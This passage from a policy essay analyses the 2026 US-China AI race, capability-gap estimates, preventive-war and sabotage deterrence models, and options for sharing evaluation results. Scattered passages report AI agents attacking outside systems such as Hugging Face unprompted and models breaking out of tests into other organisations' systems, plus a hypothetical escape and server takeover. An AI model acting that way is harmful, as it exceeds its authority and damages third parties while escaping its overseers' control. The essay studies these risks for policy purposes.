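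### An eight-month lead

The American response to published estimates in 2026 is more direct evidence, although no rival had agreed to the tests. On 1 May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's tests serve competition as well as safety. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test Chinese models and assess the state of international competition.

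The advice that followed was mostly to extend the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two weeks after CAISI's result, said people would probably look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. It urged the government to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers, saying these steps might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that America "must win the AI race with China" and warned about chip smuggling and gaps in export controls.

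That month's restrictions did hold back two American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), the restrictions lasted about two weeks, and officials imposed them under export control law because they feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added more safeguards.

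During the debate over how to release the models, David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI chief, put the American lead at six to nine months. If he was right, the leader could easily accept a two-week delay, which would use up about 6 per cent of an eight-month lead, and probably less, since Anthropic could keep working on its next model in the meantime. But the government's stated reason for the delay was weak safeguards, not that the United States had time to spare, so it might have done the same with a much smaller lead.

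Doubt about the lead also served as an argument against holding models back. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that China might well have very good unreleased models and that it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume Americans had the best. He thought Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for cutting each other off. Resolving his doubt would have required a test of China's unreleased models, not just published scores for its released ones.

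In the same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. The order was looser than the restrictions on Anthropic, and it came about six weeks after CAISI had reported a comfortable lead. If knowing the gap had made Washington more cautious, the order would probably have imposed a general rule.

### Two readings of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and early results suggested that most of the American lead had disappeared. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, and it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A few days later, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the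 lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, which surprised many in Washington.

US officials responded with threats. Bessent made his sanctions threat on Fox Business five days after the release, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Axios reported that the administration was considering a ban on all open Chinese models, though officials distanced themselves from this. By 23 July, Trump had threatened to block American access to Chinese models and Beijing had called the threats "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

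The threats were about theft and market share as much as the size of the gap. Cheap Chinese models were winning American customers, which would have worried American companies even if their own models had been a year ahead.

Sacks's reaction is the best comparison, because he commented both before and after the official hacking tests. On 17 July he said Kimi K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026). On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI published results that put the model far behind American ones at hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, publicly cited the report. Sacks backed him, writing that the panic over Kimi had to stop and that the gap was even larger counting models still in the laboratories. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026)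 reports that he also credited Trump's light regulation and said the United States would keep winning unless it sabotaged itself with needless rules.

Within about a week, then, Sacks used both a vanishing lead and a confirmed lead to support the same policy. He also relied on an assessment of one field to make a claim about American models in general. An official who wanted stricter rules for powerful models could have cited the same assessment, which found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a foothold, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

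The confirmed lead did not end the pressure on China either. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary republished five days after the test results, described restrictions on Chinese models as still very possible. It warned that a crackdown would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. It also cited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips.

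### September and November

By late July many people in the American companies wanted the option of slowing down. More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki's reason was that he thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, not that his company had time to wait (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan, 2026).

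Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), also bases its case for slowing down on danger. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. The American lead was not one of his reasons, but it limited how far he was willing to slow down.

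Trump used the lead to argue against him, telling reporters the next day that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed "some guardrails" but also worried about losing America's edge, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Sacks told Amodei that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and suspected him of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

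On the morning of his 24 September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with Bessent's proposal, made the same week, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Washington was therefore willing to seek limited agreements while it believed it was ahead, provided they did not slow US companies.

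Washington tightened its chip limits just before the Shenzhen meeting in November, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the limits would test the détente. The limits, and Bessent's defence of the American lead after the meeting, are consistent with the United States continuing to race to stay ahead. It is also pressing its advantage to some extent, since the limits exploit China's dependence on foreign chips.

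The gap estimates mostly gave officials something to cite for policies they already favoured. American chip controls began in 2022, and Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, long before these tests. A shared evaluation might serve the same purpose with more authority.

### Using a lead to buy time

Some advocates of a wide American lead want it partly for safety. Anthropic's May paper relied partly on the familiar worry that a close race weakens safety testing and regulation. A wide lead would ease that worry and give defenders time to repair software before rivals had equally capable hacking models. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they had averaged in 2025.

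Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the rival continues at full speed, the leader can delay its models only by the length of its lead before the rival catches up. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and drops to half speed. The lead shrinks by half a month each month, so the two are level after 16 months. In that time the leader has made eight months of progress, so it has postponed its most dangerous models by eight months. Slowing down more gently spreads the delay over a longer period but does not increase it.

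By this calculation, a leader without China's help would need a lead of 12 to 24 months to gain the year or two that Amodei wanted. Anthropic hoped to secure a lead of that size. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a trailing state that learns from the leader's models might slow down when the leader does. It also shows that the argument requires the leader to let its lead shrink, whereas Trump wants to keep it.

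Competition inside the leading country is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic does not have the eight-month lead over OpenAI that the United States may have over China. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro proposed a mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow down or pause together. According to a summary by Fudan University, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims. Many of those competitors are American. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same worry across the industry in July. In September, however, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

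A country can therefore use its lead to be more cautious only if its government makes its companies slow down together, or the companies agree to do so. The United States had no rule requiring this in 2026, and companies would need government help with some kinds of agreement, which could be legally difficult for competitors to make.

Getting a wide lead may also reduce the safety it is meant to provide. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China down risk conflict and have held back an international framework for safe AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it. Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.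 The objections seem stronger to me than Anthropic's argument because China responded with hostility to Amodei's own proposal, though a single public exchange cannot settle what Beijing would accept in private.

### A leader that stopped testing

In at least one case, a leader slowed down partly because it knew it was ahead. American aircraft collected debris from Soviet nuclear tests in the 1950s, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe used it to work out how the Soviet bombs were built. In the spring of 1958, President Eisenhower's science advisers judged that the United States was ahead in warhead design. They told him that a halt to testing would be to the country's advantage because the Soviet Union would find it harder to catch up.

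That August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The two countries and Britain all stopped that autumn, and none of them tested again for almost three years. The lead was only one motive. People around the world feared radioactive fallout, and the Soviet Union had announced a halt of its own in March. The United States also carried out 77 tests in 1958, more than in any earlier year, many of them in the weeks before the deadline.

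The 1958 halt in nuclear testing is a clearer case of a leader showing restraint than anything Washington did in 2026. Even then, the United States accepted the halt because stopping on both sides would protect its lead, and it did not offer to let the Soviet Union catch up. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

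## Sabotage, preventive attack or a bargain

The Soviet Union went along with the 1958 testing halt even though the halt helped keep the United States ahead. A trailing state would find a lead harder to tolerate if it expected the lead to grow until it could no longer defend itself. It could attack before the leader became too strong, sabotage the leader's AI projects, or offer to stop racing in return for some of the leader's technology.

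### A promise the leader cannot make

Fearon's first explanation for war was private information, which a shared test could reduce. His second, the commitment problem, can cause war even between states that know everything about each other. A state that is about to become much stronger may promise to treat its rival fairly, but nothing will force it to keep that promise later.

Suppose states A and B are dividing benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. They are equally strong, and each would lose 15 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of taking everything, so it expects 50 − 15, or 35. Next year A will have an AI that raises its chance of winning a war to 90 per cent. B could then expect to win only 9 of the remaining 90, less than the 15 it would lose by fighting, so A could safely leave it with nothing. B therefore expects more from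 attacking now than from waiting, which would bring it at most 10 even if A gave it all of this year's benefits.

A also expects 35 from a war now. Both states would do better if B took 40 over the ten years and A kept 60. But A could stop giving B its share as soon as A had the new AI, and B knows this.

If the new AI raised A's chance of winning only to 55 per cent, B could expect 25.5 from a later war, so A would have to offer it at least that much. With the 10 from this year, B would get 35.5 by waiting, slightly more than by attacking. Peace therefore depends on how much stronger A is about to become. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when states believe AI could let its owner dominate the others, and the likely winner can't credibly rule that out.

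A state can also make itself harder to dominate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, advises the United States to strengthen its resilience and its ability to counter AI-enabled forces, whichever country is ahead in AI. In the example, a state that did this would lose less by waiting.

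### False alarms and true ones

B may only suspect that A is close to such an AI. If B waits and its suspicion is wrong, the two states stay equal and B gets half the benefits, or 50, without a war. If B waits and its suspicion is right, it gets at most 10. Attacking is worth 35 either way, so B attacks when it thinks the chance that A is that close is above 37.5 per cent. The table shows how often war follows if B's suspicions are right as often as it thinks.

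| B's estimate that A has the project | Chance of war without a test | Chance of war if a test reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |

At 40 per cent, six in ten attacks would be mistaken without the test, and the test prevents all of them. At 20 per cent, the test causes wars that would otherwise not have happened. A RAND abstract reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* likewise suggests that uncertainty might increase the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

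Real evaluations would work less well than the table suggests because B could not trust a low score. A test would therefore be better at confirming a justified fear than at dispelling a mistaken one.

The table also assumes that A has already decided whether to start the project. In the model of Debs and Monteiro, a state decides whether to arm knowing how its rival might respond. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and there is no war. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival can respond, and a rival that expects this may attack a state that isn't arming. In the example, A would not start a project that a test was sure to expose in time for B to attack, so there would be no true alarms to confirm.

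This argument for disclosure is better than the table's, but it requires a state that can choose not to become stronger. Debs and Monteiro distinguish military investments from shifts in power caused by economic growth. AI has features of both. A government could cancel a secret military project, but its companies improve their models to win customers, and stopping them would also mean giving up the economic benefits. A shared test might then show B that A was about to become much stronger, when A had no practical way to hold back.

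### How close is too close

A state that fears a rival's project must also decide when to act. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches another's nuclear programme with imperfect intelligence. The state waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent, because the programme may stall first. It can wait too long and be surprised by the bomb, or attack a programme that was further from success than it thought. Bas and Coe find that the historical evidence fits the model, since a programme's estimated time to completion matters more to the decision to attack than whether the programme exists.

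The United States faced this decision over China. In August 1964, satellite photographs convinced American analysts that China was preparing a nuclear test site, but they doubted that it would have enough material for a bomb before the end of the year. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. With a more accurate estimate, the advisers would have known that they had one month left, and in Bas and Coe's model an attack is most likely just before a state gets the bomb. They might still have decided against attacking, because they had agreed that they would rather see a Chinese test than attack, and a State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not justify the risks.

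By this reasoning, a trailing state would care less about being eight months behind than about how soon the leader could build an AI that settled the contest. An evaluation can measure the current gap much better than the time left until such an AI is built, because nobody knows what score that AI would get. Kreps, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects a long and ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and thinks this raises the risk of miscalculation.

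Better information can also have unwanted effects. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of Bas and Coe's article, warns that improved intelligence may discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons and encourage others. It may encourage some because a government confident of seeing the danger in time will wait longer to act, giving its rival more time to finish a weapon.

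### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Katzke and Futerman apply the logic of preventive war to superintelligence. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it could escape nuclear retaliation. China and Russia would then have reason to stop an American project before it was finished, perhaps with a limited attack that they hoped would not lead to nuclear war. A rival would hold back only if it did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race.

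Shared evaluations would make the first two less likely, and would preserve the third only if they showed a narrow gap. In the safety-speed models, a wide gap is the safest result for two states to learn, because the leader has time to take care, but here it removes the trailing state's last reason to wait. Much depends on how suddenly the military advantage arrives. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved armed forces gradually, other states could keep rough parity by developing their own AI.

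In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed using the fear of attack to keep the peace. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) explains it as a counterpart to mutually assured destruction, in which rivals would use preventive sabotage against any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid.

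The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see each other's progress. A state cannot deter a project it does not know about, and one that misreads an ordinary commercial model as a bid for dominance may sabotage it needlessly. Shared evaluations could help with both problems, although each state would also learn from them when sabotage was most worthwhile.

Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that a government retaliates after an attack, when there is little doubt about what has happened. Under MAIM, a government would have to act before the dangerous AI existed, based on an estimate of how close its rival was to building it. The two governments have not agreed on what score would count as too close, and a state just below any agreed limit would have a strong reason to hide its next model.

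*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates the claim that MAIM already describes how states would behave from the claim that they should try to strengthen it. Someone could accept the first claim and still want governments to move away from MAIM. The review also notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't compete in AI. An exchange of scores between the United States and China would not reassure Russia. The theory also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although private companies make many of the important decisions in the United States.

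In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also worries that a great power might lash out if it thought its rival was close to superintelligence. He would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A shared evaluation might support assurance, but only alongside some evidence of what the leading state intended to do with its advantage.

### RAND's models and simulations

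Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, June 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Suppose each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither sabotages the other's projects and 4 if both do. If only one does, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. Each state then does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Root likewise finds that cooperation brings the most economic growth but that the states end up sabotaging each other.

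He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play is discouraging, because in many other models rivals cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other again. The final version adds dangers that both states share, such as misuse of AI, and these can give them a reason to work together. A test that revealed such a danger might therefore do more for peace than one that revealed only which state was ahead.

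RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has also run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others for sudden disruption from advanced AI. Officials can learn which choices they might face, but participants do not suffer the consequences of a real war, so we cannot use the simulations to estimate how likely a state is to attack.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as the capability gap itself. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines when states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. Discussing the paper in his newsletter Import AI, Clark raised the problem that leaders who believe AI could transform the balance of power may be more tempted to attack, even though most people would say policymakers should understand how powerful it could become.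 Officials who watched a rival's model pass a frightening test would find that belief hard to resist.

### Technology in return for restraint

A leading state can make a promise more credible by giving its rival something it cannot easily take back. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states do research that brings useful discoveries but sometimes causes accidents that harm both. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, though nobody knows which, and the first state to reach it gains a lasting advantage. The states can avoid a race if the trailing state stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them then stays the same, and the race resumes if either state breaks the deal.

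A simplified example shows how the gap affects this bargain. Suppose winning the race rather than losing it is worth 100 to each state. Sharing technology leaves the leader 10 worse off. The deal is worth 20 to the trailing state, which also saves the cost of its own research.

| Gap, in discoveries | Trailing state's chance of winning a race | Value of that chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 | Trailing state refuses |
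| 2 | 15% | 15 | Both accept |
| 3 | 5% | 5 | Leader refuses |

Both states cooperate only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the trailing state would rather race for an expected payoff of 40 than accept 20. At a gap of 3, the leader would rather run a risk with an expected loss of 5 than give up 10. In Stafford and Trager's own main example, both states also cooperate only at a gap of 2.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If winning were worth only 20, the trailing state would accept a deal at any of these gaps, because its chance of winning a race would be worth at most 8. But the leader would then risk too little in a race to give up 10 to avoid one.

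The gap needs to be in a middle range only when discoveries come fairly often, each is unlikely to be the decisive one, the stakes are high, and ordinary advances are moderately valuable. If ordinary advances are worth little, a state that is far enough behind stays out of the race with or without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no gap is safe.

Paying the trailing state in cash may not work, because the leader keeps advancing while its rival stands still. Suppose the trailing state would give up even without payment once the gap reached 5. The leader would then stop paying. At a gap of 4, the trailing state would expect this and resume the race while it still had a chance, so the leader has no reason to pay at 4 either. The same reasoning applies at 3 and 2, so the deal never starts. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the trailing state close enough to threaten a return to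 the race.

The two states do not need to monitor each other perfectly for a deal to work. Stafford and Trager also tried versions in which the trailing state can do research in secret or the leader can hide its discoveries, and some deals survived while others failed. If transformative AI is a long way off, for instance, a state that receives technology for free may gain little by funding secret research. In these versions, the states can hide what they do after the deal begins, but they both know how far apart they are at the start. Without knowing that gap, they could not tell whether it was in the range where a deal works.

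Shared evaluations suit this purpose fairly well. A trailing state that wants a deal must prove it is close enough to be a threat, and a high score on fresh questions is hard to fake. But the range of gaps at which both states would accept a deal may be narrow. If the true gap is two discoveries, a test that is off by one in either direction would lead one of the states to refuse.

Stafford and Trager use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without the bomb. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. Several were thought capable of building a bomb within a few years, so the superpowers needed their signatures. The version that the United Nations General Assembly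 approved in June 1968 promised non-nuclear states access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Some historians doubt that the United States saw this as a trade. Security guarantees from the superpowers also helped persuade states to do without the bomb. Sharing civilian technology was also risky, since some studies found that states receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons. Similarly, AI technology that the leading state shares for use in hospitals or factories might help its rival build the system it had agreed not to pursue.

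Timing could also prevent a bargain. Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal to stop a nuclear programme when it is rudimentary or nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep working. If regular evaluations showed China closing the gap, Beijing might likewise wait for better terms.

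## How the form of disclosure changes its effects

Two governments that agree to disclose something about their AI models must still decide how much. They could exchange only their testing methods, or warn each other after an accident. They could say whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold, share scores in one field such as hacking, or compare all their scores. Broadly, each option reveals more about the capability gap than the one before it.

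Suppose state A is eight months ahead of state B overall but only three months ahead in hacking. Before any disclosure, both governments know only that B is between 2 and 12 months behind, and neither has a separate estimate for hacking. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if enmity is 0.9 and full precautions take six months, a leader takes every precaution when it knows it is eight months ahead but only 56 per cent of them when it knows it is three months ahead. How many precautions A takes may therefore depend on which gap the disclosure reveals.

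### Test methods only

Several 2026 proposals for the US-China talks would have the two countries share only methods. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that one of the most valuable results would be shared approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities, such as evading a human operator's control. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a modest exchange of technical best practices and would exclude export controls and access to American models from negotiation. On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thinks the two countries' evaluation methods could converge and proposes a joint technical group that meets regularly.

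A and B would learn from such an exchange which dangers the other tests for and how thoroughly. They would learn little about the gap, although a hard test would reveal something about it. If A's hacking test includes a 50-step attack and B's best model never gets past step 10, B can guess that A's models get further. Each state could try the other's tests on its own models, but neither could check that the other uses the tests it shared. Sheehan thinks officials can still tell from a long conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

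He also makes a version of the reassurance argument. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing will assume that the rival is neglecting safety to win the race, and discussing methods could ease that fear without revealing any scores. Those who expect disclosure to speed up the race have little reason to object to sharing only methods, and the weaker side exposes almost nothing by doing so. Based on the race models, one possible side effect is that a better test may show a government that its own AI models are weaker than it thought.

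Methods can, however, help a rival build better models. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of safety work. They judge evaluations and shared infrastructure harder for rivals to cooperate on than protocols (agreed procedures) and verification mechanisms (ways to check claims about an AI system). Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know. Developers can improve a model by working to raise its score on a good test, and some testing techniques raise performance directly. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, made them much better at many tasks. Sheehan would accept sharing a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

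Chinese and American tests may already give similar results. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

### Alerts after an incident

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their proposed channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts, leaving questions of blame to other channels. It would give neither country an advantage.

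An alert shows what a model can do, so it can also help a rival estimate the capability gap more precisely. Suppose B reports that its newest model has escaped from a test and taken over a company's servers. If A's models first became capable of this three months ago, A learns that B is at most three months behind in that skill, but learns nothing about B's other skills. The affected company may be able to confirm what happened, so some alerts are easier to check than a test score.

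Some information about AI accidents becomes public even if states don't alert each other. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot acted outside their tests, and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems. An alert would reveal more to a rival if the accident had never left the laboratory. A state would also be more tempted to conceal that kind of accident, and could do so if alerts were voluntary.

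Alerts could reassure a rival even if they revealed nothing about the capability gap. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), an AI that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A prompt explanation might prevent a disastrous mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said an alert system does not require the two countries to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, said it would do little to reduce competition.

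An alert about an accident that displayed an impressive new skill might encourage the rival to pursue that skill, as those who fear acceleration would predict. The weaker state would lose little by sharing alerts, since it could decide what to report. The race models do not cover alerts, because they assume that both states already know how dangerous their AI is.

The two governments may not use the channel when they need it. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain which incidents would count, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests avoiding a long negotiation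 over such rules and starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of incidents already made public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### Crossing a danger threshold

Two states could agree on a level of ability at which they consider a model dangerous, and each could report only whether its best model had reached it. For hacking, the threshold might be completing a full attack on a simulated company network in half of all attempts. Bucknall and colleagues count setting such thresholds among the protocols that rivals could develop with relatively little exposure, but reporting whether a model has reached one reveals more than setting it.

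A state can prove that it has crossed a capability threshold, but not that it hasn't. This is a problem for the argument that disclosure reassures rivals, because the report that would calm a rival is the one the state can't prove.

An objection to threshold reports is that they reveal the gap when one side crosses first. Suppose A crosses the threshold on 10 January and B on 10 April, and each reports it immediately. For three months, B knows that A has an ability B lacks, and may start a crash programme in response. A knows that B is still vulnerable, which B wanted to hide. In April both learn that the lag was three months, without having to convert scores into time.

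Reporting on fixed dates would make it harder to tell which state crossed a capability threshold first. If the states cross three months apart and both report every six months, there is a 50 per cent chance that no reporting date falls between the two crossings. They then report "crossed" on the same date and learn only that they crossed within six months of each other. With yearly reports the chance rises to 75 per cent, but a warning that a state has crossed could arrive almost a year late.

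The states could also report confidentially to a neutral body, which would make one announcement without naming either of them. The body's rule for what to announce would determine which state learned the size of the gap.

| The body announces that | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|
| At least one state has crossed | In January, that it is first | In April, that it is three months behind |
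| Both states have crossed | In April, that it is three months ahead | In April, that A crossed first, but not when |

If the body announces only the first crossing, A never learns when B catches up, which suits people who want to protect the weaker side. If it waits until both states have crossed, B gets no proof that the ability is possible until it has it too, which suits people who fear a crash programme. Neither rule hides the gap from both states. If A learns that its lead in hacking is three months, the race model predicts that it will take less care than it would with the eight-month figure.

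Another reply to the objection is that a threshold report on a released model would reveal little, because rivals already know roughly what the model can do. A report on an unreleased model could still reveal a great deal.

The states could avoid revealing their relative capabilities by choosing a threshold that both have already crossed and reporting what safeguards they apply above it. But they would get no warning of new dangers from these reports.

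### Scores in one field

Suppose A and B share their hacking scores. A's best model completes 60 of 100 tasks and B's completes 48. A's own best model scored 48 three months ago, so A can tell that B is three months behind. B has never scored 60, so it learns only that it is 12 tasks behind. Both scores are still only minimums, because either model may be able to complete more tasks than it did in the test.

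Even accurate scores could mislead both governments. The governments would probably start by sharing scores in a dangerous field, because the safety case for sharing is clearest there, and in this example the race is also closest there. If A mistakes its three-month lead in that field for its overall lead, it takes 56 per cent of the precautions when it could safely have taken all of them. B thinks it has almost caught up and has more reason to shorten its own tests. The race models and the people who fear acceleration both predict harm in this case. A government that had been planning for a two-month gap would be only slightly reassured to see a three-month one.

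The weaker side, B, might prefer this format to full disclosure because it highlights the areas where B is strongest. B would still have to withhold the detailed results, which A could use to learn how to defend against B's models.

For defence, the relevant gap is three months, which is about how long A's software companies have to repair the flaws their own models can find before B's models can find them too. If they relied on the overall gap of eight months, they would be five months late.

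### Full scores side by side

Full scores would show A that it was eight months ahead overall, with enough time for every precaution. This would correct the impression the hacking scores gave. In the race model, a full exchange is therefore safer than a partial one if A wants to use its lead for safety.

B would also learn the larger figure, which might relieve it if it had feared a 12-month gap, or shock it if it had seen only the hacking scores. B would gain little by skipping a month of tests when it was so far behind, but its companies could still use the result to demand money and looser rules. B might turn to sabotage if it thought A's lead would soon let A dominate it.

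For those who think secrecy protects the weaker side, this is the worst format, because A would see that B was strong in hacking and weak elsewhere, and could estimate how long each weakness would last. Checking the scores might expose even more. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing may give a partner privileged access to models and testing systems, which the partner could tamper with. They suggest that rivals could instead cooperate on verifiable audits, which let outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate.

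Exchanging full scores would also give arms control negotiators some of the data they need. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control did not yet suit AI, partly because negotiators lacked the necessary data (China Daily).

### Public findings and private exchanges

Official findings about the gap are now mostly public and one-sided. In the example, an agency in A tests the models that B's companies have released and announces that B is eight months behind. B's government learns little, because the announcement contains nothing about A's unreleased models. But B's newspapers, companies and foreign customers also hear the result, and its ministers have to accept it, dispute it or retaliate. They can easily dispute it because B had no part in the test.

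In a private, mutual exchange, B's officials would learn how A's unreleased models scored, and no one outside would expect them to respond. They would also find the result harder to dismiss.

A public finding would therefore affect a race mostly by feeding domestic arguments about budgets, rules and prestige, as Sputnik did, while a private exchange would mostly change what officials believe. If publicity causes most of the harm, states should prefer the private exchange. Public findings about released models might be better if crash programmes are the greater worry, because such findings contain less new information.

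Public accusations in 2026 give some idea of how one-sided statements can escalate, although they were about theft and security rather than test scores. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, according to Lim and Kok. China rejected the accusation as groundless. Xiao describes an earlier exchange in which American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Xiao fears a cycle of escalation that could undermine the talks, and recommends avoiding new sanctions just before a meeting.

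Confidentiality also has a drawback, because companies and the public would not learn about the dangers that the tests revealed. Christiano's case for sharing depended largely on them finding out. The governments could reduce this problem by publishing a joint warning about a danger while keeping the scores private.

### Immediate or delayed

Delaying disclosure hides new abilities better than it hides the gap. If A and B exchange six-month-old scores, comparing them still shows that B was eight months behind at that time. A's old score is also still two months ahead of anything B has achieved, so it could show B that an ability it lacks is possible. With a delay of eight months, or three for hacking, B would see only what it could already do.

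But a warning is most useful when it is new. The two states could send alerts immediately and exchange scores later, though by then the scores might be too old to help either side plan.

### Who runs the test

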